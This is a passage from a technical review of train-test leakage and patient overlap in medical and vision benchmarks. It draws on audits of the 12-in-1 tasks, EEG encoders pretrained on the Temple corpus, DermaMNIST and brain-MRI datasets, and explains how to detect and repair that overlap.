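For eight of the twelve datasets, at least 94% of the test images were in another dataset's training or validation data. The remaining four, including VQA2.0, had no overlap. Although the labels differ from task to task, a label from one task can reveal the answer in another. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find the "blue striped ball" in a photograph and is later asked what colour the striped ball is.

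They collected the test images of all twelve datasets and removed them from every training and validation set. They left the test sets unchanged, so other researchers could still compare results. The total number of training samples fell by about 11%, from 5.02 million to 4.48 million. One dataset lost 23% of its images outside the test set, while another lost none.

To measure the cost, Lu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task on the full data and again on the cleaned data. They then trained one joint model on the cleaned data. The scores are averages over the twelve tasks:

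| Models | Training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve separate models | Full | 67.25 |
| Twelve separate models | Cleaned | 67.03 |
| One joint model | Cleaned | 69.08 |
| Joint model, then fine-tuned for each task | Cleaned | 69.55 |
| Joint model, then fine-tuned for each task | Cleaned, then each task's full data | 70.24 |

The drop from 67.25 to 67.03 reflects the smaller training sets (and some random variation), not leakage. Each separate model trains only on its own task, and that task's training data never contained its test images. Joint training more than made up for the drop.

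Lu and colleagues didn't train a joint model on the full data, so it is unknown how much leakage would have raised the joint model's score. That comparison would also need training sets of equal size, because extra data alone could raise the score. The audit is strong evidence that tasks can overlap almost completely, but it doesn't show how much the overlap inflates scores.

The last row of the table shows how to recover some of the lost data. Lu and colleagues trained a joint model on the cleaned data, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each task's full training set. This is safe only while the copies stay separate. The COCO copy, for example, never trained on COCO's test images, because the joint stage had excluded them and COCO's own training data never contained them.

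Developers of chest X-ray models later took similar precautions. They often train on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 X-rays from 65,379 patients. MS-CXR, a smaller dataset that tests whether a model can locate a finding described in words, uses images from the same collection. *M4CXR* (2024) removed all MS-CXR images from the training data of every other task, and *RadZero* (2025) removed the 167 MS-CXR test images from its MIMIC-CXR training data.

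Removing individual images was reasonable for everyday photographs but is less suitable for X-rays. MIMIC-CXR averages nearly six images per patient, so removing one can leave others of the same chest in the training data. To match a patient-level split, developers need to identify the patients in the test images and remove all of their X-rays from the training data.

### What a global partition costs

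How much training data is lost depends on whether the designer keeps the existing test sets. A new global partition with 80% of patients in training loses none compared with separate 80/20 splits, but it replaces the official test sets, so new scores are not comparable with published ones. Keeping the test sets and removing their patients from all training data preserves the comparison, but it can remove much of the training data. With four independent 80/20 splits over the same patients, only $0.8^4$, or 41%, of patients are in no test set, so each task's training data would shrink by about half. Lu and colleagues lost only 11% because many of their test sets shared images or were small.

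A developer can reduce this loss by training a different shared model for each target task. When the target is task A, the developer has to remove only A's test patients from the other tasks' training data. In the four-task example, A keeps its full 80% of patients and each of the others keeps 64%. But the developer then has to train four models instead of one, and none of them has a fair score on all four tasks.

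A single split for every task can also leave small tasks with too few positives in the test set. Suppose only 300 patients in a large benchmark have labels for a certain task, and 15 of them are positive. A random 80/20 partition would put three positives in the test set on average, and none at all about 4% of the time. Stratifying by each task's labels prevents the worst splits, but three positives are still too few for a useful AUROC. In cross-validation with shared folds, each patient belongs to the same fold in every task, and each fold serves once as the test set. All 15 positives then count towards the result, although the developer has to train the shared model once per fold.

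A global partition also makes every task depend on the same test patients. With four separate 80/20 splits, 59% of patients would be in at least one test set, compared with 20% under a global partition. An average over the four tasks would therefore draw on more patients with separate splits, and would usually be more precise. This is a good reason to use separate splits if a benchmark will only be used to train separate models. But a designer can't control how others use a public benchmark, and someone will probably want to train one encoder on all its tasks. A larger shared test set seems a safer way to gain precision.

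Finally, developers who check many tasks against the same people have more chances to fit their choices to those people. Bashyam and colleagues saw this happen with validation data when they used automatic search methods to find the best order for their tasks. The methods overfitted severely because they scored so many orders on one validation set. The team then tried 5,000 random orders and looked for general patterns instead, but sequences of nine or more tasks still did well in validation and poorly in testing.

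One safeguard is to keep the test labels private. Park and colleagues make the labels for their 268 held-out patients available only through a scoring program. Another safeguard is to add new patients. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* did this because early versions of its model had already been run on the main test set. It added 76 cases from unused patients in one of its sources and 316 from four other datasets, and ran no model on them until the final version of its own model was fixed.

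## Checking pretraining data for the benchmark's patients

A benchmark's split controls only the training done within the benchmark, but most models use an encoder that someone else has already trained. The data used for that earlier training may include the benchmark's test patients, which is called pretraining overlap.

Overlap between an encoder's pretraining data and a benchmark's patients is common in fields with few public datasets, because encoder developers and benchmark designers rely on the same ones. Suppose a hospital releases EEGs from 10,000 patients, and a designer labels 1,000 of them and holds out 200 for testing. If a developer has pretrained an encoder on the whole release, the encoder has trained on all 200 test patients, however carefully the designer split the 1,000. Freezing the encoder doesn't help, because its features already reflect those patients' recordings.

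### Degrees of exposure

Pretraining on EEGs usually needs no labels. Developers hide parts of each recording and train the encoder to fill them in from the rest, a method called masked reconstruction. An encoder can therefore be fitted to a patient's signal without any information about the diagnosis. How serious an overlap is depends on what the pretraining data contained:

| Pretraining data included | What the encoder may have learned |
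|---|---|
| The test recordings and their labels | The answers |
| The test recordings without labels | Features fitted to those exact signals |
| Other recordings of the test patients | Features fitted to those people |
| Other patients from the same hospital | Features fitted to its equipment, procedures and typical patients |

The last row differs from the others because no test patient is involved. The score can still be a fair estimate for new patients at that hospital, but it may be too high for other hospitals.

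Encoder features strongly reflect where the data came from. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026), a simple classifier used features from each of five pretrained encoders to tell whether a recording came from a Korean or a Western dataset. The classifier's AUROC was 1.000 with every encoder, and about 0.5 when the dataset labels were shuffled. The two datasets differ in equipment, population and processing, and the test can't show which of these differences the classifier detected. It also doesn't show that pretraining on a hospital's data raises diagnostic scores at that hospital.

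### The Temple University Hospital corpus

The clearest case of pretraining overlap involves the Temple University Hospital EEG corpus, a large public collection of clinical recordings from Philadelphia. Several popular benchmark datasets are labelled subsets of it:

- TUAB, with about 2,300 people, asks whether a recording is normal or abnormal.
- TUEV, with 370 people, asks which of six kinds of event a stretch of signal contains.
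- TUSZ asks whether a stretch of signal contains a seizure.
- TUEP, with 200 people, asks whether a patient has epilepsy.

These four datasets form one source family, and the same patient can be in more than one of them. An encoder pretrained on TUSZ may therefore have trained on data from patients who are also in TUEP.

Helwan, Henni and Abou-Abbas (2026), in *NOMAD-EEG*, listed which of their test datasets were in the pretraining data of earlier encoders, using each encoder's paper, documentation or released code. The table below shows their findings for the Temple data, with the amounts of pretraining data that Zare gives:

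| Encoder | Pretraining data | Temple data included | Temple data left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | Six datasets | Training parts of TUAB and TUEV | Test parts of TUAB and TUEV |
| LaBraM | 2,500 hours | TUSZ and TUEP | None listed |
| CBraMod | Over 9,000 hours | Parent corpus | None listed |
| EEGMamba | 16,724 hours | Parent corpus | None listed |
| REVE | Over 60,000 hours | Parent corpus | Recordings in TUAB and TUEV |

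Even where the entry is "None listed", the developers may have removed some data. But if the list is complete, each of the four Temple datasets overlaps with the pretraining data of at least three of these five encoders.

A new split can increase a benchmark's overlap with a model's pretraining data. BIOT's pretraining, for example, included supervised tasks, but the official TUAB split keeps the test patients out of its training data. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) uses its own split of TUAB, with 931 of the 2,326 people in the test part. Some of those 931 probably come from the official training part, so BIOT may have trained on their recordings and labels. The new split puts each person in only one part, but that doesn't prevent overlap with the data used to pretrain BIOT.

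Overlap also occurs outside the Temple data. Helwan and colleagues found that LaBraM, REVE and EEGMamba had all trained on Siena, a dataset of seizure recordings. Zare lists CHB-MIT, a collection of recordings from children with epilepsy, among BIOT's pretraining datasets. *NeurDuo-EEG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks LaBraM's result on the KaggleERN dataset because LaBraM had trained on it. Each of these papers covers only the datasets it uses, so a designer can't rely on any one of them for a complete list. The designer also has to name the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the encoder's weights), since developers may release several versions trained on different data.

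### Removing recordings without removing patients

Helwan and colleagues say that REVE's developers removed the recordings in TUAB and TUEV from the pretraining data, but they don't say whether the developers also removed those patients' other recordings. Removing only the benchmark's recordings can leave the same patients in the pretraining data, as with the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR.

Suppose a test set has 250 patients with one recording each, and 100 of them have another recording in the parent corpus. Deleting the 250 test recordings leaves 100 test patients, or 40%, in the pretraining data. EEG features can identify people months later, so the remaining recordings could give the encoder information about these patients.

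Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also removed data by recording, excluding every recording in their test datasets when they pretrained their own encoders on the Temple corpus. They point out that splitting a benchmark by subject doesn't by itself keep its subjects out of the pretraining data.

Helwan and colleagues instead held out the test patients of TUAB and TUSZ when they pretrained a larger version of their encoder, NOMAD-EEG. Their pretraining data also included all of TUEP and TUEV, so a developer following this approach needs to check those datasets for the held-out patients too.

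Patient identifiers are sometimes missing or misleading. The prepared versions of TUAB and TUSZ that Helwan and colleagues used have none on their stored segments. CHB-MIT has 24 case folders but only 23 patients, because the folder "chb21" holds later recordings of the child in "chb01". A developer who removed only the folder "chb01" would leave that child's later recordings in the data.

### Does overlap raise scores?

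In *NeuralBench*, Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) compared 14 neural networks on 36 EEG tasks. Six of the networks were pretrained encoders, some of which had trained on the test datasets. Banville and colleagues kept the affected results and marked them with hatched bars. They noticed no clear trend suggesting that overlap improved scores, but they warned in a caption that the marked scores could be too high.

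This is only weak evidence that overlap is harmless. The encoders differ in architecture and in the rest of their pretraining data, and these differences could easily hide a modest benefit from overlap. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement, and Banville and colleagues describe TUAB as close to saturation. They also fine-tuned every encoder, which may have overwritten some of what it had learned about individual recordings, so a frozen encoder could behave differently.

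Comparing a pretrained encoder with an untrained copy of itself removes differences in architecture. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained encoders and an untrained copy of each on five datasets. Five of the six encoders had pretraining data from Temple, which is also the source of two of the test datasets, TUAB and the smaller TUSL.

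Of the 30 pairings of encoder and dataset, five showed a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Two of those five were on the Temple datasets, which account for 12 of the 30 pairings. This is the proportion expected if overlap made no difference, but five results are too few to tell whether it did.

The sizes of the gains don't follow the known overlaps either. On TUAB, pretraining raised LaBraM's AUROC by 0.061 and CBraMod's by only 0.034, even though CBraMod had trained on TUAB's parent corpus and TUAB is not among LaBraM's listed pretraining datasets. However, the two encoders again have different architectures, and LaBraM may have trained on some TUAB patients through TUSZ or TUEP.

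Helwan and colleagues trained two versions of NOMAD-EEG, the smaller one on 147 hours of data from TUEV. The larger one had 5.6 times as many parameters and 47 times as much training data, including all of TUEP without its labels. It was not significantly better than the smaller version on any test dataset, including TUEP. However, TUEP has only 200 patients, so a gain of a few percentage points there could have gone undetected.

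Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared 23 frozen pretrained encoders with untrained copies on 34 datasets, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect predictions. Pretraining raised kappa by 0.120 more on sleep and clinical tasks than on tasks that involve imagined movements or brief brain responses. To test whether known overlap explained this difference, they removed the encoder-dataset pairs that had it, and the difference was still 0.113. Known overlap therefore explains very little of the difference, although it could still affect individual scores.

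To test what information pretraining depends on, they also scrambled the timing within each four-second stretch of EEG while keeping its overall frequency content and the relationships between channels. An encoder pretrained on the scrambled signals had an average kappa of 0.349 on real EEGs, compared with 0.347 for one pretrained on the originals. The benefit of pretraining therefore doesn't require memorising the original waveforms. Patient overlap could still affect the results, because frequency content alone can identify a person.

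Together, these results make it unlikely that unlabelled overlap gives a large, general benefit, at least for the encoders tested. They don't rule out a benefit of one or two percentage points, which could change the ranking of closely matched models.

### A study with three separate groups of people

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They trained the encoder on one group of people, trained a small classifier on the encoder's frozen features using a second group, and tested on a third, so no test subject could influence the encoder or the classifier.

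The experiment used four datasets: one of imagined movements, one of brain responses to events, one of sleep stages, and TUAB. For each dataset, the researchers trained two encoders on the same recordings, starting from the same random weights. One encoder learned only to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal. The other also learned to predict the task's labels, with a weight of 0.02 on the label error.

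Each dataset had about 24,000 training segments, so the encoders trained on each segment roughly 170 times in this first stage. The researchers then made two copies of the encoder that had used labels. They continued training one copy in the same way and the other without labels, for twice as long as the first stage. They trained a new classifier at each checkpoint so that changes in the score couldn't be due to an outdated classifier.

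These are the kappa scores on the two tasks where labels made the most difference:

| Encoder training | Imagined movements | Brain responses |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, no labels | 0.074 | 0.005 |
| First stage, with labels | 0.367 | 0.277 |
| Labels throughout both stages | 0.291 | 0.260 |
| Labels in the first stage only | 0.146 | 0.013 |

Labels from some people helped the encoder classify others. The groups were separate, so recognizing the test subjects can't explain the gain. Most of the gain disappeared when training continued without labels, even though the encoder remained almost as good at reconstruction.

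This suggests that exposure to labelled recordings is a bigger concern than exposure to unlabelled ones. On these two tasks, an encoder could train on the same recordings many times without labels and still learn almost nothing useful for predicting them. But on sleep stages and TUAB, reconstruction alone produced useful features, and labels added much less. Unlabelled overlap could therefore matter more for clinical tasks like those in the Temple datasets.

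The study compares training with and without labels, but none of its encoders trained on the test subjects, so it doesn't measure the effect of overlap.

A direct test could use two encoders and two groups of test patients. Both encoders would train on the same background data, but encoder A would also train on unlabelled recordings from group 1, and encoder B on the same amount of data from group 2. The researchers would then train a classifier for each encoder on a third group and test both encoders on groups 1 and 2. With $s_{A1}$ as encoder A's score on group 1, and so on, the effect of overlap is

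$$\frac{(s_{A1}-s_{B1})+(s_{B2}-s_{A2})}{2}$$

Suppose A scores 0.86 on group 1 and 0.83 on group 2, while B scores 0.84 and 0.85. A leads by 0.02 on group 1 and B leads by 0.02 on group 2, so the estimated effect is the average of the two differences, 0.02. If one encoder is better overall, its advantage raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. A difference in difficulty between the groups cancels too, because each subtraction compares scores on the same group. Repeating the test with several random groupings would show how much the estimate varies.

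### What a designer can do about overlap

The strictest response is to exclude every affected encoder, but in a field with so few data sources, this can leave almost nothing to compare. Helwan and colleagues left LaBraM out of their TUEP comparison because it had trained on TUEP. They kept REVE, CBraMod and EEGMamba, although all three had trained on the parent corpus. Applying the rule consistently would have removed four of the seven encoders they compared with their own. The other three had trained on other Temple subsets, so they may also have trained on some TUEP patients.

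Marking the affected results, as Banville and colleagues did, keeps the comparison complete. A mark is more useful if it shows the degree of exposure, since training an encoder on test labels is a much bigger concern than training it on other patients from the same hospital.

Readers also need to know whether the overlap favours the winner. On TUEP, NOMAD-EEG had the highest accuracy, 0.640, even though several rivals had been pretrained on that dataset and it had not. Any benefit from pretraining on TUEP would have helped the rivals, so it can't explain the lead. On TUEV, NOMAD-EEG had been pretrained on the unlabelled test recordings, whereas REVE's developers had removed them. Helwan and colleagues label the TUEV result as in-domain, meaning that the test data come from a source used in pretraining. They also fine-tuned NOMAD-EEG to get its best TUEV scores but kept the rival encoders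 frozen. So its lead on TUEV is much weaker evidence that it is the better encoder.

Retraining an encoder without the test patients removes the overlap, but it can take a lot of compute and requires the original data and code. It also tests a new encoder, so the result may not apply to the published one that people use. Removing data doesn't necessarily make an encoder worse, though. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained their own version of REVE after excluding the recordings in their test datasets. Its average kappa over six datasets was 0.368, compared with 0.347 for the published version. The two versions differed in other ways, including the amount of pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exclusions.

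The remaining option is to choose test data outside every known pretraining set. Jeon and colleagues added four kinds of task from outside Temple for this reason. Helwan and colleagues added recordings from 15 young people with autism and from 149 people with or without Parkinson's disease. With new data, a designer can compare all the encoders on the same terms without retraining them, as long as the lists of pretraining data are complete.

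Outside data can have other problems. Zare tested five encoders on CAUEEG, a Korean dataset for detecting dementia and milder cognitive impairment. The encoders had AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.677, while a classifier using simple signal measurements reached 0.734. The task and the population had also changed, so losing the benefit of overlap may not explain the encoders' poor results. CAUEEG also lacks general patient identifiers, so Zare had to split it by recording. On a subset of 172 recordings that the dataset marks as free of patient overlap, the classifier using simple measurements still had a higher AUROC than REVE (0.717 versus 0.565).

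For a new public benchmark, outside data are probably the best basis for the main results. The designer can still report marked results on TUAB and similar datasets so readers can compare them with those in older papers.

### Forecasting models and reused time series

Clean test data can run out as more developers add public datasets to their pretraining collections. This has largely happened already with forecasting models, which predict the next values in a series such as electricity demand. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced 401 datasets used by 22 of these models. Only about 24 of them (6%) had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any model. Copies are hard to find because different collections rename, rescale or shorten the same series. For example, one electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in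 two collections and "ECL" in a third.

Overlap in time can also improve forecasts, even when the test series is absent from training. Meyer and colleagues trained a small model on other series, including seven stock indices, then tested it on the S&P 500 during the market crash of early 2020. When the training data for those indices ran through 2020, the average error up to 1 May was about 190 points, compared with 217 when the data stopped in December 2019. The other indices had fallen in the same crash, so they gave the model information about the test period.

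Patients' EEGs don't usually share an event in this way, so this kind of leakage is less of a concern for them. The closest parallel is data from patients at the same hospital, who share equipment and procedures.

Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers pretrain on anything and having benchmark designers provide test data collected after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. In a medical benchmark, these new recordings can still come from patients in the pretraining data. Someone who has an EEG at Temple next year may already be in the corpus from an earlier visit, so the designer would still have to check patient identifiers or collect data from a hospital that has never released any.

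## Finding and repairing overlap in a released benchmark

A designer can check patient identifiers before releasing a benchmark. In benchmarks already in use, the identifiers are often missing because whoever repackaged the data kept only the images and labels. An auditor then has to work out where the records came from. A repair also affects people who have published scores on the old version.

The audit has five steps:

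1. Trace each record to its original release and recover the identifier of its patient, lesion or recording.
2. Hash the content of every record to find exact copies.
3. Search for near-copies with image embeddings and check the candidate pairs by eye.
4. Count the overlap for every pair of tasks and every pair of parts.
5. Score existing models separately on the overlapping and the clean test cases.

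### Recovering identifiers

The original release often has identifiers that the benchmark lacks. The UCR auditors, for example, matched sensor traces to the raw files to learn which silicon wafer each came from. DermaMNIST, the skin-lesion dataset in MedMNIST v2, is distributed as pixel arrays without file names, but its source, HAM10000, gives a lesion identifier for every image. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, got the file names for each split from MedMNIST's developers and used them to look up the lesions in HAM10000.

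If nobody has the file names, the pixels can sometimes replace them. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited brain-tumour scans from Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The most widely used collection, Nickparvar, merges three sources and has no patient identifiers. One of the three, a release on the repository figshare, does have them. Vangala and colleagues shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, subtracted its average brightness and scaled the result to unit length. The similarity of two images is then

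$$\rho(x,x') = \sum_i x_i x'_i$$

which is 1 for identical images, even if one is brighter or has more contrast. When a Kaggle image matched a figshare image, it inherited that image's patient identifier.

This kind of matching can fail without producing an error. The figshare files store each image column by column, so a program that reads them row by row finds no matches, just as it would if there were no overlap. An auditor should therefore first run the program on a few known copies. It is also useful to test images that should not match. Nickparvar's scans without tumours come from a different source, and none of them matched a figshare image, as expected.

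### Exact copies and near-copies

A hash is a short code computed from data, and identical data always give the same code. It's best to hash the decoded image or sound, because two files with the same content can differ in format or metadata. In *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification*, Al Tawil, Bin Sheeha and Aburub (2026) hashed the decoded audio of 3,541 heart recordings and removed 301 copies before splitting the rest.

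Hashing misses any copy that has been resized, cropped or recompressed. In Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photographs, every file has a different hash, yet Abhishek and colleagues confirmed 1,402 pairs of duplicates. They found them by comparing the images' embeddings, the features an encoder computes. One reviewer looked at all 1,425 pairs with a similarity above 0.95, and a second reviewer agreed on 99.6% of them.

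A stricter similarity threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more copies. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) measured both errors on everyday photographs they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered. At a threshold of 0.95, at most two in ten million non-matching pairs counted as matches, but the search found only 16% of the altered copies. Even at that error rate, comparing every pair in a set of 10,015 images, about 50 million pairs, could produce roughly ten false matches.

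Medical scans produce many more false matches because they all show the same anatomy in nearly the same position. Vangala and colleagues tried a common perceptual hash, a code based on an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. It flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection, although byte comparison and pixel correlation had found no copies there. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) warns of the same problem with brain scans and recommends checking candidate pairs at the pixel level.

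For HAM10000, Abhishek and colleagues reviewed the 1,000 most similar pairs of images in bands of 100. They found 18 pairs that show the same lesion but have different lesion identifiers. All 18 were among the first 500 pairs, so the team considered it very unlikely that any others remained.

That conclusion seems too strong. HAM10000's identifiers link about 3,200 pairs of images, so more than 2,000 pairs showing the same lesion must rank below the top 1,000. Two photographs of one lesion from different angles can look less alike than photographs of two different moles, so the 18 pairs are a minimum.

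### Tabulating the overlap

With the identifiers in place, the auditor can calculate what share of the patients in each test set are also in each training set, much as Lu and colleagues did with photographs in the 12-in-1 audit. Repeating the count for hospitals is also worthwhile.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, did both for models that answer questions about scanned tissue slides. Most of the data come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose barcodes identify the hospital, the patient and the slide. The researchers compared eight training collections with four test sets. Here are four of the results:

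| Training collection | Test set | Shared patients | Shared hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA, training part | WSI-VQA | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 11.0% |

WSI-VQA has no patients in both its training and test sets, but a model trained on WSI-Bench has trained on data from every patient in the WSI-VQA test set. Within WSI-Bench, 83.1% of test patients are also in the training set.

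An auditor who can't get the split file can still estimate the overlap from the number of records per patient, using the earlier formula for the chance that a test record has a companion in training. Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, checked an equivalent formula on four datasets of cervical smear cells. The formula reproduced the measured overlaps, which ranged from 0% to 99.97% depending on how many cells came from each microscope image.

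### Scoring overlapping and clean cases separately

The quickest way to look for an effect on scores is to compare an existing model's results on overlapping and clean test cases. Zhang and colleagues did this with WSI-LLaVA, a published model. It scored 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points higher on overlapping cases in each of four question subsets.

The four matching results are weaker evidence than they appear. They aren't independent, because one subset contains another. The largest gap comes from a subset with only 14 clean questions, of which the model answered nine correctly. One more correct answer would have cut the gap from 7.5 points to 0.4. Even in the subset with the most clean questions (58), a 95% interval for the gap would run from about −10 to +17 points.

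Overlapping cases may also be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to training. Ramos and colleagues tested the model OpenCLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy was 67.7% on the 2,281 photographs with a near-copy in its training data and 53.5% on the others. Its accuracy on a random sample of 2,281 photographs was 54.8%, so the small size of the overlapping group doesn't explain the gap. But photographs that many websites copy might show their subjects more clearly.

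Overlap can lower measured accuracy instead of raising it when the copies have conflicting labels. Ramos and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet and found that its accuracy was 80.4% overall but only 30.2% on the 789 test images with an identical copy in the training set. Of these copies, 778 had a different label in training, and the network often predicted that label. It correctly classified the 11 images whose labels matched. An auditor should therefore separate copies with matching labels from copies with conflicting ones before averaging.

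### DermaMNIST: two repairs and two different scores

HAM10000 has 10,015 images of 7,470 skin lesions. Of these lesions, 1,956 have more than one image, taken from different angles or at different magnifications. DermaMNIST's designers split the images 70:10:20 without keeping each lesion together. Abhishek and colleagues reported these overlaps:

| Parts | Images | Lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test | 886 | 641 |
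| Training and validation | 440 | 332 |
| Validation and test | 128 | 113 |
| All three | 51 | 40 |

In total, 1,006 lesions, or 13% of them, were in more than one part.

The figure of 886 is probably the number of matching pairs rather than test images. Abhishek and colleagues matched the parts with a database join, which returns a row for every pair, so a test image with two training images of the same lesion appears twice. Randomly splitting the images of these lesions 70:10:20 would give about 900 such pairs. When they repaired the overlap, the test set shrank by only 778 images.

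Of the 18 duplicate pairs the metadata missed, five were split between training and test and two between training and validation. A repair that relied on the published lesion identifiers would have left those seven in place.

Abhishek and colleagues made two new versions. For DermaMNIST-C ("corrected"), they moved overlapping images into the training part. For DermaMNIST-E ("extended"), they used all of HAM10000 for training and took the validation and test images from a 2018 skin-lesion competition. The last column is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on images 28 pixels wide:

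| Version | Training | Validation | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | 7,007 | 1,003 | 2,005 | 0.735 |
| DermaMNIST-C | 8,215 | 573 | 1,227 | 0.825 |
| DermaMNIST-E | 10,015 | 193 | 1,511 | 0.676 |

Accuracy rose by nine percentage points after the repair, although removing leakage normally lowers scores. This doesn't show that the leakage was harmless, because the repair also gave the model 17% more training images and removed 39% of the test images. The removed images all showed lesions with several photographs, so lesions with a single photograph make up a larger share of the new test set.

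The change in test cases could account for the whole rise. Suppose the extra training images made no difference. The original model would then have got 82.5% of the 1,227 clean test images right, or about 1,012. It got about 1,474 of all 2,005 test images right, which leaves 462 correct among the 778 removed images, or 59%. The removed images would then be much harder than the rest, perhaps because doctors take more photographs of unusual lesions. Even if leakage had raised the model's accuracy on them from 50% to 59%, removing them would still have raised the overall score.

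Scoring the original model on the 1,227 clean images would show how much of the rise comes from the test cases and how much from the new training set. Measuring the effect of the leakage would take two more training runs. One would leave out the companions of the test images, and the other would leave out an equal number of unrelated images with the same diagnoses. Any difference between the two models' scores on the original test set would come from the companions. Abhishek and colleagues didn't run these tests, and they warn readers not to compare scores on the original and corrected versions.

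The drop from 0.735 to 0.676 on DermaMNIST-E combines the loss of any benefit from leakage with the effects of harder test cases and a larger training set, so it doesn't measure leakage either. The test images come from a competition whose organisers deliberately included data unlike the training data. But 0.676 is probably the most useful of the three numbers for someone who wants to know how a model will do on photographs from elsewhere.

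A repaired dataset needs a version number. *Improving Diagnostic Accuracy of Pigmented Skin Lesions With CNNs* (2025) reports results on a DermaMNIST-C with 8,208 training, 575 validation and 1,232 test images. These sizes differ from those above by the seven images that Abhishek and colleagues moved because of missed duplicates, so two slightly different datasets seem to be in use under the name DermaMNIST-C.

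### The brain-tumour MRI audit

In October 2026, Vangala and colleagues published an audit of the Kaggle brain-tumour collections, on which many papers report accuracies above 98%. The figshare source has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 per patient, so a random split by image will put slices from almost every patient in both the training and test sets.

Of Nickparvar's 1,600 test images, 460 (28.8%) had a near-copy in the training set. The researchers could trace 201 test images to figshare, and 192 of those (95.5%) came from patients who had another slice in the training set. In SARTAJ, a second collection, 88 of the 394 test images had exact copies in the training set. Because 83% of SARTAJ is also in Nickparvar, anyone who trains a model on one and presents the other as an outside test is mostly testing on the training data.

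They trained nine networks on Nickparvar, then scored each one on the full test set and again without the 460 near-copies. Average balanced accuracy was 0.009 higher without the near-copies. The best network, ConvNeXt-T, scored 0.950 both times, and the weakest rose from 0.589 to 0.622.

Vangala and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The copied images may be harder than the others, which would fit the improvement in the weaker networks. Twelve rounds of training on randomly altered images may be too few for a network to memorise individual scans. Or the task may be so easy that memorising adds nothing. In support of the last explanation, they trained a classifier using only file size, image dimensions and compression settings. It distinguished scans with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy of 0.959, because the two groups mostly come from different sources.

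They tried to test the first explanation with two models that had not trained on these collections. One scored 3.5 points higher on the copied images and the other scored 10.1 points lower, so the question remains open.

The stable scores provide little information about patient overlap. Vangala and colleagues removed near-copies from the test set, but most of the remaining figshare images probably still had other slices from the same patient in the training set. The team also didn't retrain the networks.

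Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, retrained four networks on the original 3,064 slices, among which they found no exact copies. They divided the slices into five folds in two ways. The first kept all of a patient's slices in one fold, while the second assigned slices individually, with the same fold sizes and the same number of each tumour type. Each slice was tested once under each scheme. The networks' balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher when the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. For ResNet-50, it was 0.982 instead of 0.939, so overlap reduced the measured error by about 70%.

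This is much better evidence that patient overlap matters, since the test cases were identical. But the training sets still differed, because splitting by slice lets a model train on nearly all the patients. Li and Oluwadare therefore ran a second experiment in which they kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices from other patients with slices from the test patients. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 5.9 points across four combinations of network and fold, and only one of the gains was significant after correction for multiple tests.

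Ghosh and colleagues used a similar design with more training runs on SIPaKMeD, a cervical-cell dataset. Its 4,049 cell images come from 966 fields (single views through a microscope). They kept the test cells, the number of training cells and the number of fields constant, and varied only whether the training cells included neighbours from the test fields. Including them raised accuracy by 1.73 percentage points (95% interval 0.95 to 2.51). Adding 43% more fields without any neighbours made no difference, so the gain came from leakage rather than more varied training data.

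### CTSCAN: the same scans under two splits

Ivchenko (2026), in *CTSCAN*, examined a much larger change in scores. The benchmark has 10,423 slices from 89 chest CT cases, and a model has to mark the pixels that show three kinds of lung abnormality. The score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the set of pixels the model marked, $A$, with the correct set, $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

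If each set has 100 pixels and 50 are in both, the score is 0.5.

The original program split the slices individually, and all 89 cases ended up in both the training and test parts. Ivchenko's new split assigns whole cases, 70 to training, 9 to validation and 10 to testing, and checks that no case is in two parts. He trained the same networks three times under each split:

| Network | Slices split individually | Cases kept together |
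|---|---|---|
| FPN | 0.667 | 0.207 |
| U-Net | 0.710 | 0.247 |

Neighbouring slices of a CT scan are nearly identical, and a model can score higher on this task by remembering where an abnormality is as well as what it looks like. That may be why the drop is so much larger than in the brain-tumour study, where the model only had to name the type of tumour.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The new test set has only ten cases, and all three runs used the same split, so their spread (a standard deviation of 0.05 for the FPN) doesn't show how the score would vary with other patients. The models also trained on 70 cases rather than 89. Repeating the comparison with several groups of held-out cases would give a better estimate. Even with these problems, a drop of 0.46 for both networks is too large for the original score to be believable.

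### Choosing a repair

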